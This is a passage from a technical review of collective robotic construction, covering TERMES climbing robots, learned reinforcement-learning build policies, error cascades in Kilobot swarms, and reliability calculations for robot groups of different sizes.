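The factor *n*² is there to make ramps worthwhile. Robots may need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ramp blocks to reach level *n* of a tower, and they earn nothing for placing them. A block on the third level earns nine points, which is enough to justify a three-block ramp. Removing a block deducts the points earned for placing it, so a robot cannot gain points by repeatedly placing and removing the same block.

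The training method is called asynchronous advantage actor-critic. The network has two main outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. After *k* steps, the training program compares what happened with what the critic expected:

*A* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *γ*<sup>*k*</sup>*V*(state after *k* steps) − *V*(state at the start)

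The *r* terms are the rewards received, *V* is the critic's estimate, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program makes the first action more likely if the advantage, *A*, is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if *A* is negative.

Four robots trained together on each simulated site, and all updated a single shared network. The target structure and the starting blocks changed at random between episodes. Training took almost nine days on a desktop computer. Afterwards each robot ran its own copy of the network, so the same policy could control a group of any size.

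### Built, but rarely finished

Sartoretti and colleagues tested the policy on six structures of 12 to 56 blocks, with groups of 1 to 20 robots. For each structure and group size, they ran 100 trials on an empty site and 100 on a site with blocks already scattered on it. On four of the structures, the success rate rose to nearly 90% as the group grew. Groups of eight were the fastest, although the robots had trained only in groups of four. The robots also learned to use the scattered blocks, which sped up the work.

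These figures count a structure as built even if scaffolding still stands around it. The robots typically removed 60–75% of the scaffolding, and only 2–3% of trials ended with the structure complete and the site clear.

The policy was also slow, though the published results do not support the statement by Srinivasan and colleagues that its makespans were 100 times the minimum. That figure probably comes from Lam and colleagues, who compared up to 2,000 steps with an optimal 11 to 17. In the original study, 2,000 steps is the time limit for trials with a single robot. Group trials stopped at 1,000 steps, so no successful group trial took more than 91 times the minimum.

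Srinivasan and colleagues' own data allow a better estimate. They ran the learned policy with eight robots and counted the total actions in successful trials. Dividing that total by eight gives the approximate number of steps, assuming that the count includes every robot at every step.

| Structure | Total actions, learned policy | Approximate steps | Fewest possible steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
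| 1 | 3,040 | 380 | 11 | 35 |
| 2 | 1,026 | 128 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 3,056 | 382 | 13 | 29 |
| 4 | 3,252 | 407 | 17 | 24 |
| 5 | 2,804 | 351 | 17 | 21 |
| 6 | 1,276 | 160 | 15 | 11 |

Even these ratios are not a fair comparison, because the optimal plans used many more robots, which could bring in blocks from anywhere along the border instead of from four corners. But the optimal plans also always cleared the scaffolding, which the learned policy seldom did. Total actions are a fairer measure of wasted effort, and the learned policy took 7 to 17 times as many as Srinivasan and colleagues' planner.

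### A reward that led to holes

The policy did much worse on the other two structures, a pyramid and a cube. On the pyramid, the robots hurried to the upper levels and often left holes in the base that they could not fill later. They did this because the factor *n*², meant to encourage ramps, made a block on the third level worth nine times as much as one on the ground. A robot that removed such a block to repair the base would lose that reward.

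On the cube, the robots had trouble building scaffolding along every face, and sometimes seemed to work against one another.

The reward table also contains a loophole. Placing surplus scaffolding during building carries no penalty beyond the time it takes, and each piece later earns a point when a robot removes it. A policy could therefore score more by building scaffolding it did not need. Sartoretti and colleagues report redundant scaffolding, but they attribute it to the attraction of the high blocks. In trials with one robot, the policy placed and removed blocks about 3 to 13 times as often as an earlier planner designed to keep the number of these operations low.

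Zhao and colleagues anticipated a different problem with their building robots. If each correctly placed piece earns a reward, a group of robots may collect most of the rewards and leave out the last few pieces. The researchers therefore made the reward for completing the structure larger than the reward for a single piece.

### Stable structures without a plan

In *Learning to Build*, the policy determines both the shape of the structure and the order of work. The task specifies only targets the structure must touch and obstacles it must avoid, all in a vertical plane. One robot arm stacks square and trapezoidal blocks without glue until they connect the ground to every target.

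Before each step, a program lists the possible placements by lining up an edge of a new block with an edge of one already in place. It deletes any placement that would cause a collision or make the structure unstable. To judge stability, it uses a method called rigid-block equilibrium, which looks for a set of forces between the blocks that would hold them all still. The policy then scores each remaining placement:

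score = sum over all points of (predicted presence of blocks × reward at that point)

The network predicts where blocks will be if the arm makes a given placement and continues from there, giving less weight to later blocks. The reward is highest at the targets and falls off smoothly around them, because rewarding only contact with a target would make learning very slow. A small deduction at every point discourages unnecessary blocks.

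Wang and colleagues trained the policy five times on 15 tasks. The resulting policies solved 13 or 14 tasks on average, and the best one solved all 15 in simulation. That policy was then tested on a real arm, with a camera that checked the blocks after every placement. It completed 12 of the 14 tasks attempted, ten on the first try and two on the second. The researchers left out the remaining task because its structure was barely stable.

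In two of the completed tasks, the real structure differed from the simulated one because the policy had adapted to small placement errors. The policy could not always recover from these errors, and one long task failed in all six attempts as they accumulated.

In *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments* (Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho, 2026), two real robot arms built an arch in three dimensions. One arm placed each block while the other held up the arch's free end. A learned policy chose the type and exact position of each block. In training, the policy earned points for covering a marked strip of ground and lost a point if the arch collapsed.

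The arms built one arch with a camera measurement before every step and another from a plan computed entirely in advance. The first arch stayed closer to the intended line. This supports adjusting the work as it proceeds, but the comparison covers only one pair of arches, and Vallat and colleagues give no success rate. It is also weak evidence about learned coordination, because one policy made all the decisions and the arms had fixed roles.

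### From simulators to groups of real robots

Zhao and colleagues come closer to collective construction with learned control. Their wheeled robots drive under hollow blocks, lift them and carry them into place. They can also move and unfold ramps to reach a second storey. In one task, a team builds the shape of a written character. In another, two teams compete for enough parts to make only one building.

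The policy learned in a fast, simplified simulator, where it built the character in 97% of trials. In a more realistic simulator, the success rate fell to 47%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to timing. In the first simulator, all the robots finish each action at the same moment, but real robots take longer to turn than to drive straight, so they end up in combinations of positions that never occurred in training.

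To prepare the policy for these situations, Zhao and colleagues recorded them in the realistic simulator and used them as starting points for more training in the fast one. This training, combined with random variation of the simulator's settings, raised the success rate to 77%. The same changes raised the success rate in the contest between two teams from 43% to 67%. These percentages all come from simulators. The researchers also ran both tasks on real robots, where policies without the extra training had a fairly low success rate.

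In *Tessellated Biomes*, teams of three physical four-legged robots built walls, steps and columns 0.6 to 1.4 metres high without using learning. A central computer calculated their movements, and the shape of the blocks corrected small placement errors. The paper leaves learning to future work.

### Planning with language models

Language models offer another way to avoid writing a program for every job. A person describes the task in words, and the model assembles a plan from skills the robot already has. In *ActionReasoning* (2026), several language-model agents divide the planning for one simulated arm that stacks bricks. 3D Printing Industry describes a Carnegie Mellon system in which a language model directs a drone that builds with blocks. The builds improved when the model received feedback on errors and revised its plan. Both systems direct a single machine, so they provide little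 evidence about groups of robots.

*Skill Sequence Planning for Collaborative Multi-Robot Construction* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's plan still needs to be checked against what the robots can do. The model can instead translate the task into a formal problem for a conventional planner, but the plan is then only as reliable as the translation.

Their own system uses no language model at this stage. It generates the formal problem directly from a digital model of the building, and a conventional planner determines which robot should use which skill and when. A person reviews a plain-language description of the steps before the robots carry them out. In simulation, two arms assembled a wooden frame of five studs, with one placing the timber and the other nailing it. The arms worked in turn, and the planner received the exact position of everything from the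 simulator.

### Can anyone rely on a learned policy?

There is a proof that ideal robots following the TERMES rules will finish any structure that compiles, but no such proof exists for these learned policies. At a 90% success rate, one attempt in ten fails, and nobody can identify the failures in advance by inspecting the network's millions of parameters.

One response is to check every action before a robot carries it out. Zhao and colleagues use rules that block impossible or unhelpful actions, and the policy chooses from the rest. For example, a robot underneath a block must turn to face forward before it drives out. Such rules also shorten training, but they reintroduce some of the hand-written knowledge that learning was meant to replace.

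A check can also miss problems that its model leaves out. The stability test in *Learning to Build* only classifies structures as stable or unstable, so barely stable structures pass. Two such structures failed at the first attempt after small disturbances. The test also does not account for the shape of the gripper, which hit other blocks in all four attempts at another task.

Even a perfect check of each step would not guarantee completion. Vallat and colleagues note that a poor choice can leave the structure standing but make its collapse inevitable several steps later. The TERMES safety checks avoid dead ends only because they are used with a map that the compiler has already tested.

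A stronger safeguard is to let a learned policy make only decisions that cannot spoil the structure. The TERMES proof holds whichever branch a robot takes at a fork, so a learned policy could pick the branch and reduce wandering, as long as it never ignored a branch where work remained. Srinivasan and colleagues use a program that splits a structure into parts, and they suggest that a learned policy could build each part, though they tested only an exact solver for this. Sartoretti and colleagues propose using a conventional planner to clear the scaffolding that their robots leave behind.

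Testing a policy on many structures can show how often it fails. If it completes 300 randomly chosen structures without a failure, its true failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. This bound applies only to structures chosen in the same way. When Wang, Kirschner and colleagues moved all the targets and obstacles sideways together, their policy still solved about 80% of tasks for most of the distances moved, but it solved about 50% on layouts halfway between two training tasks.

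## Do guarantees survive when robots make mistakes?

A proof applies only to robots that behave as it assumes, and the TERMES proof assumes that they never make mistakes. Central plans and chains of command depend on similar assumptions. Supporters of self-organisation expect the group to tolerate mistakes because it isn't building an exact shape, and supporters of learning expect a policy to adapt to them. How far these guarantees and expectations hold depends on how often real robots make mistakes and whether the group can recover. The TERMES project is a good test case because its researchers published a detailed record of errors.

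### Ten staircases in four hours

Werfel and colleagues had one robot build the same three-block staircase ten times in a row over four hours. It travelled more than 80 metres and used almost three full battery charges.

| Action | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 36 | 0 |
| Attach a block on the ground | 20 | 2 |
| Attach a block on top of the structure | 10 | 1 |
| Follow the edge to the entry point | 41 | 0 |
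| Detect the entry point | 41 | 5 |
| Align on top of a block | 342 | 1 |
| Align midway between two blocks | 70 | 1 |
| Turn 90 degrees | 240 | 4 |
| Detect the edge of a block | 36 | 2 |

The robot completed 820 of 836 actions (98%), but it failed in 3 of 30 attempts at attachment, the step that changes the structure. With so few attempts, its true failure rate for attachments could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

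The five missed entry points did no harm, since the robot only made an extra lap. It could not correct the other 11 failures by itself. For minor errors, such as getting stuck during a turn, a person corrected the robot by hand and let it continue. After larger errors, the researchers put the robot back on the ground without a block and restarted it.

The journal paper lists six larger errors and Petersen's thesis lists seven. Both include a low battery that the robot failed to report, dust on a sensor, a fault in the robot's internal communication, a fall from the structure and two mistakes in detecting an edge. The thesis adds a badly placed block. The paper probably leaves the block out because it counts only errors that stopped the robot from continuing, and someone could have straightened the block without a restart. The robot also picked up six more blocks than it tried to attach, which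 fits this explanation if it lost one at each of six restarts.

This extra error may be the most serious of the seven for a group. Restarting a robot clears the robot's own fault but leaves a bad block in the way of every robot that follows.

Tests of separate skills had gone better. In one, a robot made 240 moves between blocks and 244 quarter turns without an error, and in another it carried and placed a block 20 times without failing. The two demonstrations with three robots were also free of errors, but they involved only 12 placements. Even with a 10% failure rate, robots would complete 12 placements in a row about 28% of the time. They would complete all 32, counting the 20 in the carrying test, only about 3% of the time, so the failure rate under those conditions was probably below 10%. The longer trial also exposed the robots to dust, flat batteries and communication faults.

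### Errors that delay the group and errors that stop it

The consequences of an error depend mainly on where it leaves the robot or the block. Petersen's thesis describes the following cases:

| Error | Consequence for the group |
|---|---|
| A robot misses the entry point | It makes an extra lap |
| A robot loses sight of the structure | The others carry on without it |
| A robot falls off the structure | The others go round it |
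| A robot gets stuck on the structure | It may block everyone behind it |
| A badly placed block creates a cliff | No robot can use that path, though other branches may stay open |
| A robot loses track of its position | It may put blocks in the wrong places or travel against the arrows |

A fall can severely damage a robot, but it is better for the group than a robot that stays on the path.

TERMES robots can recover from many small errors by trying again. For example, a robot that has not gripped a block within six seconds reverses, realigns itself and tries again. *Autonomous Assembly* says TERMES aims for robots to notice and correct local errors before they become a problem for the whole group. But the robots cannot sense whether they have attached a block successfully, so they cannot correct failed attachments this way, even though attachment is the action that most needs it.

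A row of five sites shows how one mistake can spread. Each site should end up one block high, the arrows run from left to right, and the first two blocks are in place. A robot steps down onto the third site and mistakes the bare ground for a block, the kind of error Petersen reports from the staircase trial.

| Robot | What it does | Heights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | Takes site 3 for finished and places its block on site 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
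| Second | May not build on site 3 because site 4 is higher, so it builds on site 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Third | Finds no permitted site and carries its block away | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |

This is an error cascade because the second robot makes the damage harder to repair even though it follows every rule. Later robots will keep carrying blocks over the gap and away again, as they would on a finished structure.

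The proof relies on an unfinished site never being lower than the next site along an arrow. After the first robot's mistake, site 3 is unfinished and lower than site 4, so the guarantee no longer applies. Robots could also use this rule to detect errors, since any robot that finds such an arrangement can infer that something has gone wrong. Petersen similarly suggests that a robot that meets a cliff where the map shows none could conclude that it is lost and look for a way off.

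### How errors compound

A failure rate that seems tolerable for one block becomes a serious problem over a whole structure. If each placement succeeds independently with probability *p* and any failure ends the build, the chance of completing *n* placements is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Reliability of one placement | 10 placements | 100 placements | 1,000 placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
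| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At the staircase trial's 90% reliability, about 3 attempts in 100,000 would complete 100 placements, compared with about 90 in 100 at 99.9% reliability. A structure ten times as large requires one-tenth the failure rate for the same chance of success.

Both assumptions are simplifications. Many failures are not fatal, because a slightly crooked block may still be climbable and a cliff may close off only one branch. If only one failure in ten were fatal, robots with 90% reliability would complete 100 placements 37% of the time.

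Failures are not independent either. A dirty sensor affects every reading until someone cleans it. Such faults can make the simple formula too pessimistic. Suppose a dirty sensor spoils every placement on one job in ten, and nothing goes wrong on the others. The average reliability per placement is still 90%, but nine jobs in ten succeed, which is more than the formula predicts.

Errors also accumulate faster when they share a fixed cause, because they tend to go in the same direction. When small placement errors built up and their learned policy failed on a long task, Wang and colleagues traced the errors partly to an uneven table and imperfect calibration of the arm. If each block in a row is placed one millimetre too far to the right relative to the last, the 25th is about 25 millimetres out. If the errors were equally likely to go left or right, they would partly cancel, and the typical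 deviation would be about five millimetres.

Errors can also travel from robot to robot. *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior* (2017) reports on 1,000 small robots running a simple algorithm that counts communication steps from a source. The algorithm was well understood in theory but highly sensitive to rare errors that emerged only in large groups. Construction robots that count sites from a seed depend on a similar chain of correct steps, although the robots in this study were not building anything.

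### Checks that look ahead

One remedy is to keep a failed action, such as placing a block crooked, from making the structure impossible to finish. That happens only if the crooked block, or something built because of it, prevents some of the remaining work. A robot may be able to avoid this outcome even though it cannot always avoid the original error.

*Environmentally-Mediated Coordination in Natural and Robot Swarms* (Petersen, 2022) lists "predictive local checks" as a way to limit the spread of errors. In the original TERMES checks, a robot tests whether a placement is allowed now. In a predictive check, it uses nearby information to judge whether an action could lead to an error that prevents completion. Such checks can raise the chance of success in large structures by orders of magnitude.

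The benefit depends so strongly on size because the risk of failure compounds with each placement. If a check reduced fatal failures from 10% of placements to 1%, a three-block staircase would succeed 97% of the time instead of 73%. For 100 placements, the chance of success would rise from 0.003% to 37%, an improvement of nearly 14,000 times. But a large relative improvement can still leave a poor result. With 1,000 placements, the chance of success would be only 0.004% even with the check.

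Extra checks also take time, because a robot that refuses a placement has to carry its block to another site or off the structure. They can undermine the original guarantee too, because a new reason to refuse could leave no permitted site anywhere. The designers would then have to prove again that the rules cannot cause a deadlock.

### Taking out the wrong block

Werfel and colleagues acknowledge that serious failures, such as a broken robot or a misaligned block, are inevitable in a large enough system, even if each one is very unlikely. When one happens, the robots need a way to undo their work.

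Werfel, Bar-Yam and Nagpal (2005), in *Construction by Robot Swarms Using Extended Stigmergy*, proposed a method for flat structures made of blocks that exchange data with their neighbours. A robot can remove a block only if two adjacent sides are free, so reaching one in the interior means clearing a way to it:

1. Extend a horizontal and a vertical line from the wrong block to the edges of the structure. These lines define four overlapping regions, called quadrants.
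2. Rule out any quadrant that contains the marker where construction began. Choose the remaining quadrant with the fewest blocks.
3. The blocks in this quadrant signal robots to remove them and to attach nothing more there. Some robots switch from building to dismantling.
4. Once the wrong block is out, the robots rebuild the quadrant under the normal rules. Work elsewhere can continue throughout.

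The paper also gives rules for taking a structure apart without breaking it in two. A robot may remove a block that has only one neighbour. It may also remove a block that has two neighbours on adjacent sides, if another block fills the corner site that touches both and so keeps them connected. Robots remove the block at the marker last, because they use the marker's signal to find the structure.

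Repairing one mistake can take a lot of work. If the wrong block is in the centre of a 21-by-21 block square, each quadrant contains 121 blocks, including the wrong one, so robots must remove 120 sound blocks to replace it. The chance of a new mistake then grows with each block they replace, as it did in the original construction. At 99% reliability per block, the robots would have about a 30% chance of replacing all 121 without a new mistake, and at 99.9%, an 89% chance.

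The proposal is an outline and leaves open how the group discovers the error. It also depends on electronics in every block, which TERMES blocks lack. Without electronics, a robot would have to check whether each of the eight surrounding sites was occupied before it could safely remove a block, and Werfel and colleagues saw no straightforward way to carry out the quadrant repair. Petersen later designed a block with magnets that a robot could switch off by touch. It worked, but she did not have time to program the robots to use it.

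Chen and Petersen (2022) took a different approach in *Decay-Based Error Correction in Collective Robotic Construction*. Very simple robots remove material at random while the builders keep working, as *Error Correction in Large-Scale Distributed Robotic Construction Systems* explains. The builders replace blocks that belong in the structure, but their rules give them no reason to replace misplaced ones. Errors therefore tend to disappear over time, even if no robot notices them or has an overview of the structure. Chen developed the method in a simulator and reports that it made construction significantly more reliable.

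A rough calculation shows that removing blocks at random can create more errors than it fixes. Suppose that robots can reach every block in the same 441-block square and remove one at a time, and that builders fill each hole before the next removal. Removing one particular wrong block would take 441 removals on average, compared with at most 121 for a targeted repair at the centre. If 1% of replacements went wrong, the other 440 replacements would introduce about four new errors. The group would remove errors faster than it made them only if the failure rate were below about one in 440.

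Blind decay therefore works best with reliable builders. Its main benefit is that errors need not be permanent, so a closed path can reopen. But someone has to decide when to stop the removals, because the structure never stays finished while they continue, and TERMES robots have no way to test whether it is complete.

Chen has since worked on robots that shape terrain by moving earth, using an algorithm designed to tolerate errors in their movements. Mistakes are easier to correct with earth, because a robot can push a misplaced heap again without detaching it first.

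### What each view would have to add

Compiled rules still need a stronger theorem showing that the group reaches the target from any state, including states the rules could never have produced. This property is called self-stabilisation. To have it, TERMES robots would need to be able to remove blocks and get past stuck robots. Petersen thinks the most useful extension would be for robots to sense obstacles, including dead robots, and build around them. In a first trial, one robot built its own steps over a wall of unknown height in 23 minutes, but it had no blueprint to follow. Preventing navigation errors would also help. Huang and colleagues' newer robot uses a camera to detect the crossed dotted lines that mark each grid cell, so it can check its position against the map as it moves.

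The ramp rule of Napp and Nagpal comes close to self-stabilisation. If a robot drops material in the wrong place, that material becomes part of the ground, and the proof still applies from there as long as its conditions hold. A limited number of such mistakes may make the ramp larger than necessary but will not prevent the robot from reaching its goal. The rule tolerates them because it guarantees a passable slope rather than an exact shape. Not every self-organising system is resilient in this way. The robotic ants, for instance, need protection against a wrong setting more than against a misplaced block.

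A central planner needs regular measurements of the structure and a way to plan from a half-built state that contains mistakes. Its schedule also has to allow for irregular delays, but Rameš and Surynek use fixed durations. Picking up a block took an average of 15 seconds in the separate skill test, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, but an average of 40 seconds in the staircase trial, with a standard deviation of 47 seconds.

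Groups that share work or follow a temporary leader need evidence that does not come from the robots' own reports. Worcester and colleagues used a depth camera, which can provide such evidence, but it missed too much to be sufficient. Learned policies need to be trained on damaged and crooked structures and tested for long enough for errors to accumulate. Wang and colleagues also call for training that accounts for what the arm can reach without a collision, and for more accurate simulation of stability.

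A convincing test of any of these systems would have several physical robots build a structure of at least 100 blocks. Researchers would deliberately misplace some blocks and leave a robot stuck on a path, without intervening. The largest structure in Petersen's account of TERMES was a ten-block staircase, which one robot built from a fixed list of commands.

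## Do more robots make a group more reliable?

Using more robots is an obvious precaution when some are bound to fail. *Collective Construction of 2D Block Structures with Holes* gives the ease of replacing damaged robots as a reason for building with many identical ones. *Optimizing robotic swarm based construction tasks* (2021) states that the number of robots in its system affects only the speed of the work, because the robots coordinate through the structure. Similar claims are common outside construction. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), a study of human–robot teams, calls swarms inherently robust because their members are alike, no single unit controls them and they can reorganise.

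The arithmetic behind the claim is simple. If each robot fails with probability *p*, and one working robot is enough to finish the job, a group of *N* robots fails only if all of them do. Its reliability, *R*, is then

*R* = 1 − *p*<sup>*N*</sup>

With *p* = 0.1, one robot is 90% reliable and a group of three is 99.9% reliable. But the formula assumes that failures are independent and that a failed robot does not hinder the others. Researchers have mostly tested these assumptions on tasks other than building, such as moving as a group, fetching objects or agreeing on a measurement. The study closest to construction uses robots that dig.

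### Why a dead robot can do less harm than a half-working one

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, analysed a group of robots that use radio to stay together, move towards a beacon and surround it. They considered how each of six faults in a few robots would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved robots that stopped moving but stayed in radio contact.

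A total power failure, though the worst fault for the robot itself, does the group the least harm because the others treat the dead robot as an obstacle and drive round it. In a partial failure, a robot's motors can stop while its radio keeps announcing its position. The others are programmed to stay in contact with their neighbours, so the stalled robot holds them back.

Winfield and Nembrini put both kinds of failure into one formula:

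*R* = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup> − *p*<sub>6</sub><sup>*N*</sup>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is a robot's probability of motor failure and *p*<sub>6</sub> its probability of total failure. The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot fails totally. The table uses their example values, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.001 and *p*<sub>6</sub> = 0.1.

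| Robots | Chance of no anchor | Chance that all are dead | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 10% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 99.0% | Practically zero | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | Practically zero | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | Practically zero | 36.8% |

The best group size is only three or four robots, even though motor failure is a hundred times rarer than total failure. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that one robot with failed motors will hold the group in place and make the task fail, whereas in simulation the group could sometimes pull free. Winfield and Nembrini still call swarms robust overall.

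### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect on ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Each robot could tell whether it saw an infrared beacon but not where the beacon was. Robots that saw it kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots that did not, which moved the whole group towards the beacon. This movement needed at least five robots.

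They distinguished three types of failure. A robot might stop completely, lose its infrared sensors and wander off, or lose only its motors. For complete and motor failures, they timed how long the group took to leave the failed robot behind, running each case ten times.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| One robot, if it caused no delay | 328 seconds |
| One complete failure | 387 seconds |
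| Two complete failures | 453 seconds |
| One motor failure | 879 seconds |
| Two motor failures | 1,279 seconds; four of ten runs never reached the beacon |

A robot that failed completely delayed the group by about one minute, while a robot with failed motors and working signals delayed it by more than nine. With two robots of the second kind, up to three healthy ones stayed behind even when the rest got through.

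To estimate reliability, Bjerknes and Winfield used a formula for a system that works as long as at least *k* of its *N* parts do:

*R* = sum from *i* = *k* to *N* of C(*N*, *i*) × *q*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*−*i*</sup>

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. The chance that one robot still works after time *t* is *q* = e<sup>−*t*/*M*</sup>, where *M* is the average time before a robot fails. The calculation uses eight hours for *M*, based on an earlier study of 13 robots. If five of ten robots are enough, the formula gives a reliability above 99% after 100 minutes and 84% after four hours.

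This first estimate ignores anchoring. For the worst case, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a group can get clear only if at least 90% of its robots work. They also estimated that it needs 87.9 seconds per member to do so, because a larger group moves more slowly and has further to go. Their formula then gives the following results:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
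|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17.3 | 8 | Below 1% |

Doubling the group doubles the number of failures it can tolerate, but roughly quadruples the number of failures likely before it gets clear. With more reliable robots, this becomes a problem only in larger groups. If the average time before failure rises from 8 to 24 hours, the largest group with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to 70.

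The figures for large groups are rough because the 90% rule comes from trials with ten robots and the calculation treats every failure as the worst kind. The trials are much stronger evidence that a partial failure can do more harm than a complete one.

Bjerknes and Winfield limit the formula to teamwork, where a task needs several robots at once. TERMES robots work in parallel, and any one of them could finish a structure alone, so the group doesn't need to keep a minimum number of robots working. But if one robot blocks the only path, extra robots only lengthen the queue. Oğuz and colleagues also warn that redundancy can worsen the obstruction caused by faulty robots.

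Researchers still often test only the easier kind of failure, in which robots stop taking part. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), groups continued foraging, navigation and search tasks after losing some members this way. Such a test shows that a group can manage with fewer robots, but it doesn't show whether the group can cope with a robot that misleads the others.

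### More robots for the same budget

Extra robots also cost money, and a fixed budget may buy either one good robot or many poor ones. Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026), in *Split over n resource sharing problem*, simulated this choice for robots that have to cover an area, as robot vacuum cleaners do. They divided a fixed total floor area among *n* disc-shaped robots, so each robot's width shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*. At first, the group covers new ground at a rate proportional to

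*n* × width × speed, or √*n* × speed

If small robots are as fast as large ones, more robots cover the area faster. If speed falls in proportion to a robot's width, group size makes no difference. If speed falls in proportion to a robot's area, one large robot is best.

Soma and colleagues then kept the speed constant but made smaller robots more likely to break down. When each of 1,000 robots had about a 0.7% chance of stopping at each time step, the group still outperformed a single robot. When the chance was about 5%, the single robot outperformed the group, as it did every other group size tested under this harsher failure model. Soma and colleagues assumed that the single robot would never fail, which favours it, and that broken robots would not get in the way, which favours the groups.

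### How one false number spreads

A group can also fail without any robot breaking down. In *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior*, Gauci and colleagues tested groups of 10, 100, 256, 504 and 1,001 Kilobots, robots about three centimetres wide. The robots stood still in a tight hexagonal pattern and exchanged numbers by infrared. Each had to work out how many steps it was from a "seed" robot, which always sent the number 0. Every two seconds, the others applied one rule:

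own value = lowest value received from a neighbour + 1

In theory, the values settle quickly and correct themselves if the seed moves or robots disappear. Suppose robots A to E stand in a line from the seed, and B once sends 1 instead of 2. The table shows the values they send if they all update at the same time, with false values in bold.

| Period | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
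| 1 | 1 | **1** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **3** | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **4** |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

B recovers at once because A still sends the right value. But C has already used B's false value to calculate its own, and D and E then go wrong too. This is an error cascade, since C, D and E all apply the rule correctly.

Errors that are too high tend to fade, because each robot uses the lowest value its neighbours send. In a sheet of robots, C usually has a second neighbour that is as close to the seed as B and sends 2. If B sends 3 by mistake, C still uses the 2 and gets the right answer. But if B sends 1, C uses the 1, however many correct neighbours it has.

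A low value also lasts longer as it passes from robot to robot. Real robots don't update at the same moment, so a false value held for one update period can overlap with two of a neighbour's periods, then three of the next robot's. Low values rarely arise in the first place, but they can when a corrupted message passes the error check, or when a robot misjudges a distance and mistakes a more distant robot for a neighbour.

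Gauci and colleagues ran five trials with each group. The group of ten robots stayed stable, and the group of 100 recovered between cascades. In the groups of 256 and 504, the cascades began to overlap. The group of 1,001 never settled, even in 30-minute trials.

They then arranged 104 robots in a line and made them send false low values at known rates. The formula they tested gives the share of time in which the robot *g* steps from the seed is correct:

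share correct = product from *j* = 2 to *g* of (1 − 0.76*j*/*K*)

*K* is the average number of periods between one robot's own errors. The factor 0.76 reflects how often one false period makes two of a neighbour's periods false. At the lowest error rate, *K* was 4,629, so each robot made a mistake about once every two and a half hours. The formula still predicts that the tenth robot will be in error about 1% of the time and the last one nearly 60%. The measurements agreed well with the formula at all four error rates tested.

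More reliable robots do help a large group, but the standard each robot must meet rises with the size of the group. Gauci and colleagues argue that greater reliability would barely help. They calculate that if each of 1,000 robots makes an error once in 100 periods, the average time between errors is two seconds, and that at once in 1,000 periods it rises only to 3.2 seconds. But this calculation counts only whether any robot makes an error in a period. The number of errors falls tenfold, from about ten per period to one. If each robot made an error once in 100,000 periods, the group would average more than three minutes between errors.

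The alternative is to stop an error near its source, for example by accepting a lower value only after several messages confirm it. This slows the response to real changes, but the delay might be acceptable in construction, since a wrong count can lead to a misplaced block.

### Repairing robots before they fail

Many real faults develop gradually, which gives a robot time to get out of the way. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated robots that fetched objects while their motors and sensors wore out. Under one policy, a worn robot drove back to base for service or replacement. Under the other, it shut down where it was and a new robot started from the base. The table shows how many more objects groups collected in 15 minutes when worn robots returned to base than when they shut down in place.

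| Setting | 5 robots | 10 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, robots know their position | +64% | +110% | +137% |
| Open floor, robots must stay linked to the base | −60% | +109% | +209% |
| Corridors, robots know their position | +76% | +65% | +96% |
| Corridors, robots must stay linked to the base | – | +950% | +100% |

Robots that shut down became obstacles. Working robots spent longer nearby while steering around them, so some failed in the same place and made the obstacle bigger. In the corridors, failed robots could block the way completely. The exception on the open floor occurred because five robots were too few to maintain a chain of links to the base and got stuck, whereas a new robot could at least use the part of the chain already in place.

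These gains are partly due to the fault detector, which flagged robots too early for the shutdown policy to work well. When O'Keeffe gave that policy ideal detection and the best threshold, the two policies differed by 6% or less in six of the 11 comparable cases. Returning to base was still up to 50% better in some cases, but it was 16% worse for five robots in corridors and 78% worse for five robots that had to stay linked. Climbing robots would benefit mainly from getting off the structure before a fault could leave them blocking it.

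### Recognising and moving a stalled robot

Some robots will stall without warning. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) had three real robots dig magnetic pellets out of a tunnel three metres long and wide enough for two robots. A fourth robot, switched off, lay across the middle. The active robots exchanged no messages and had no information about the fourth.

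Each robot kept a map of where it had bumped into walls and where into other robots. Recent bumps counted for more, because the scores faded with time. On each contact with another robot, it estimated the chance that the other had stalled:

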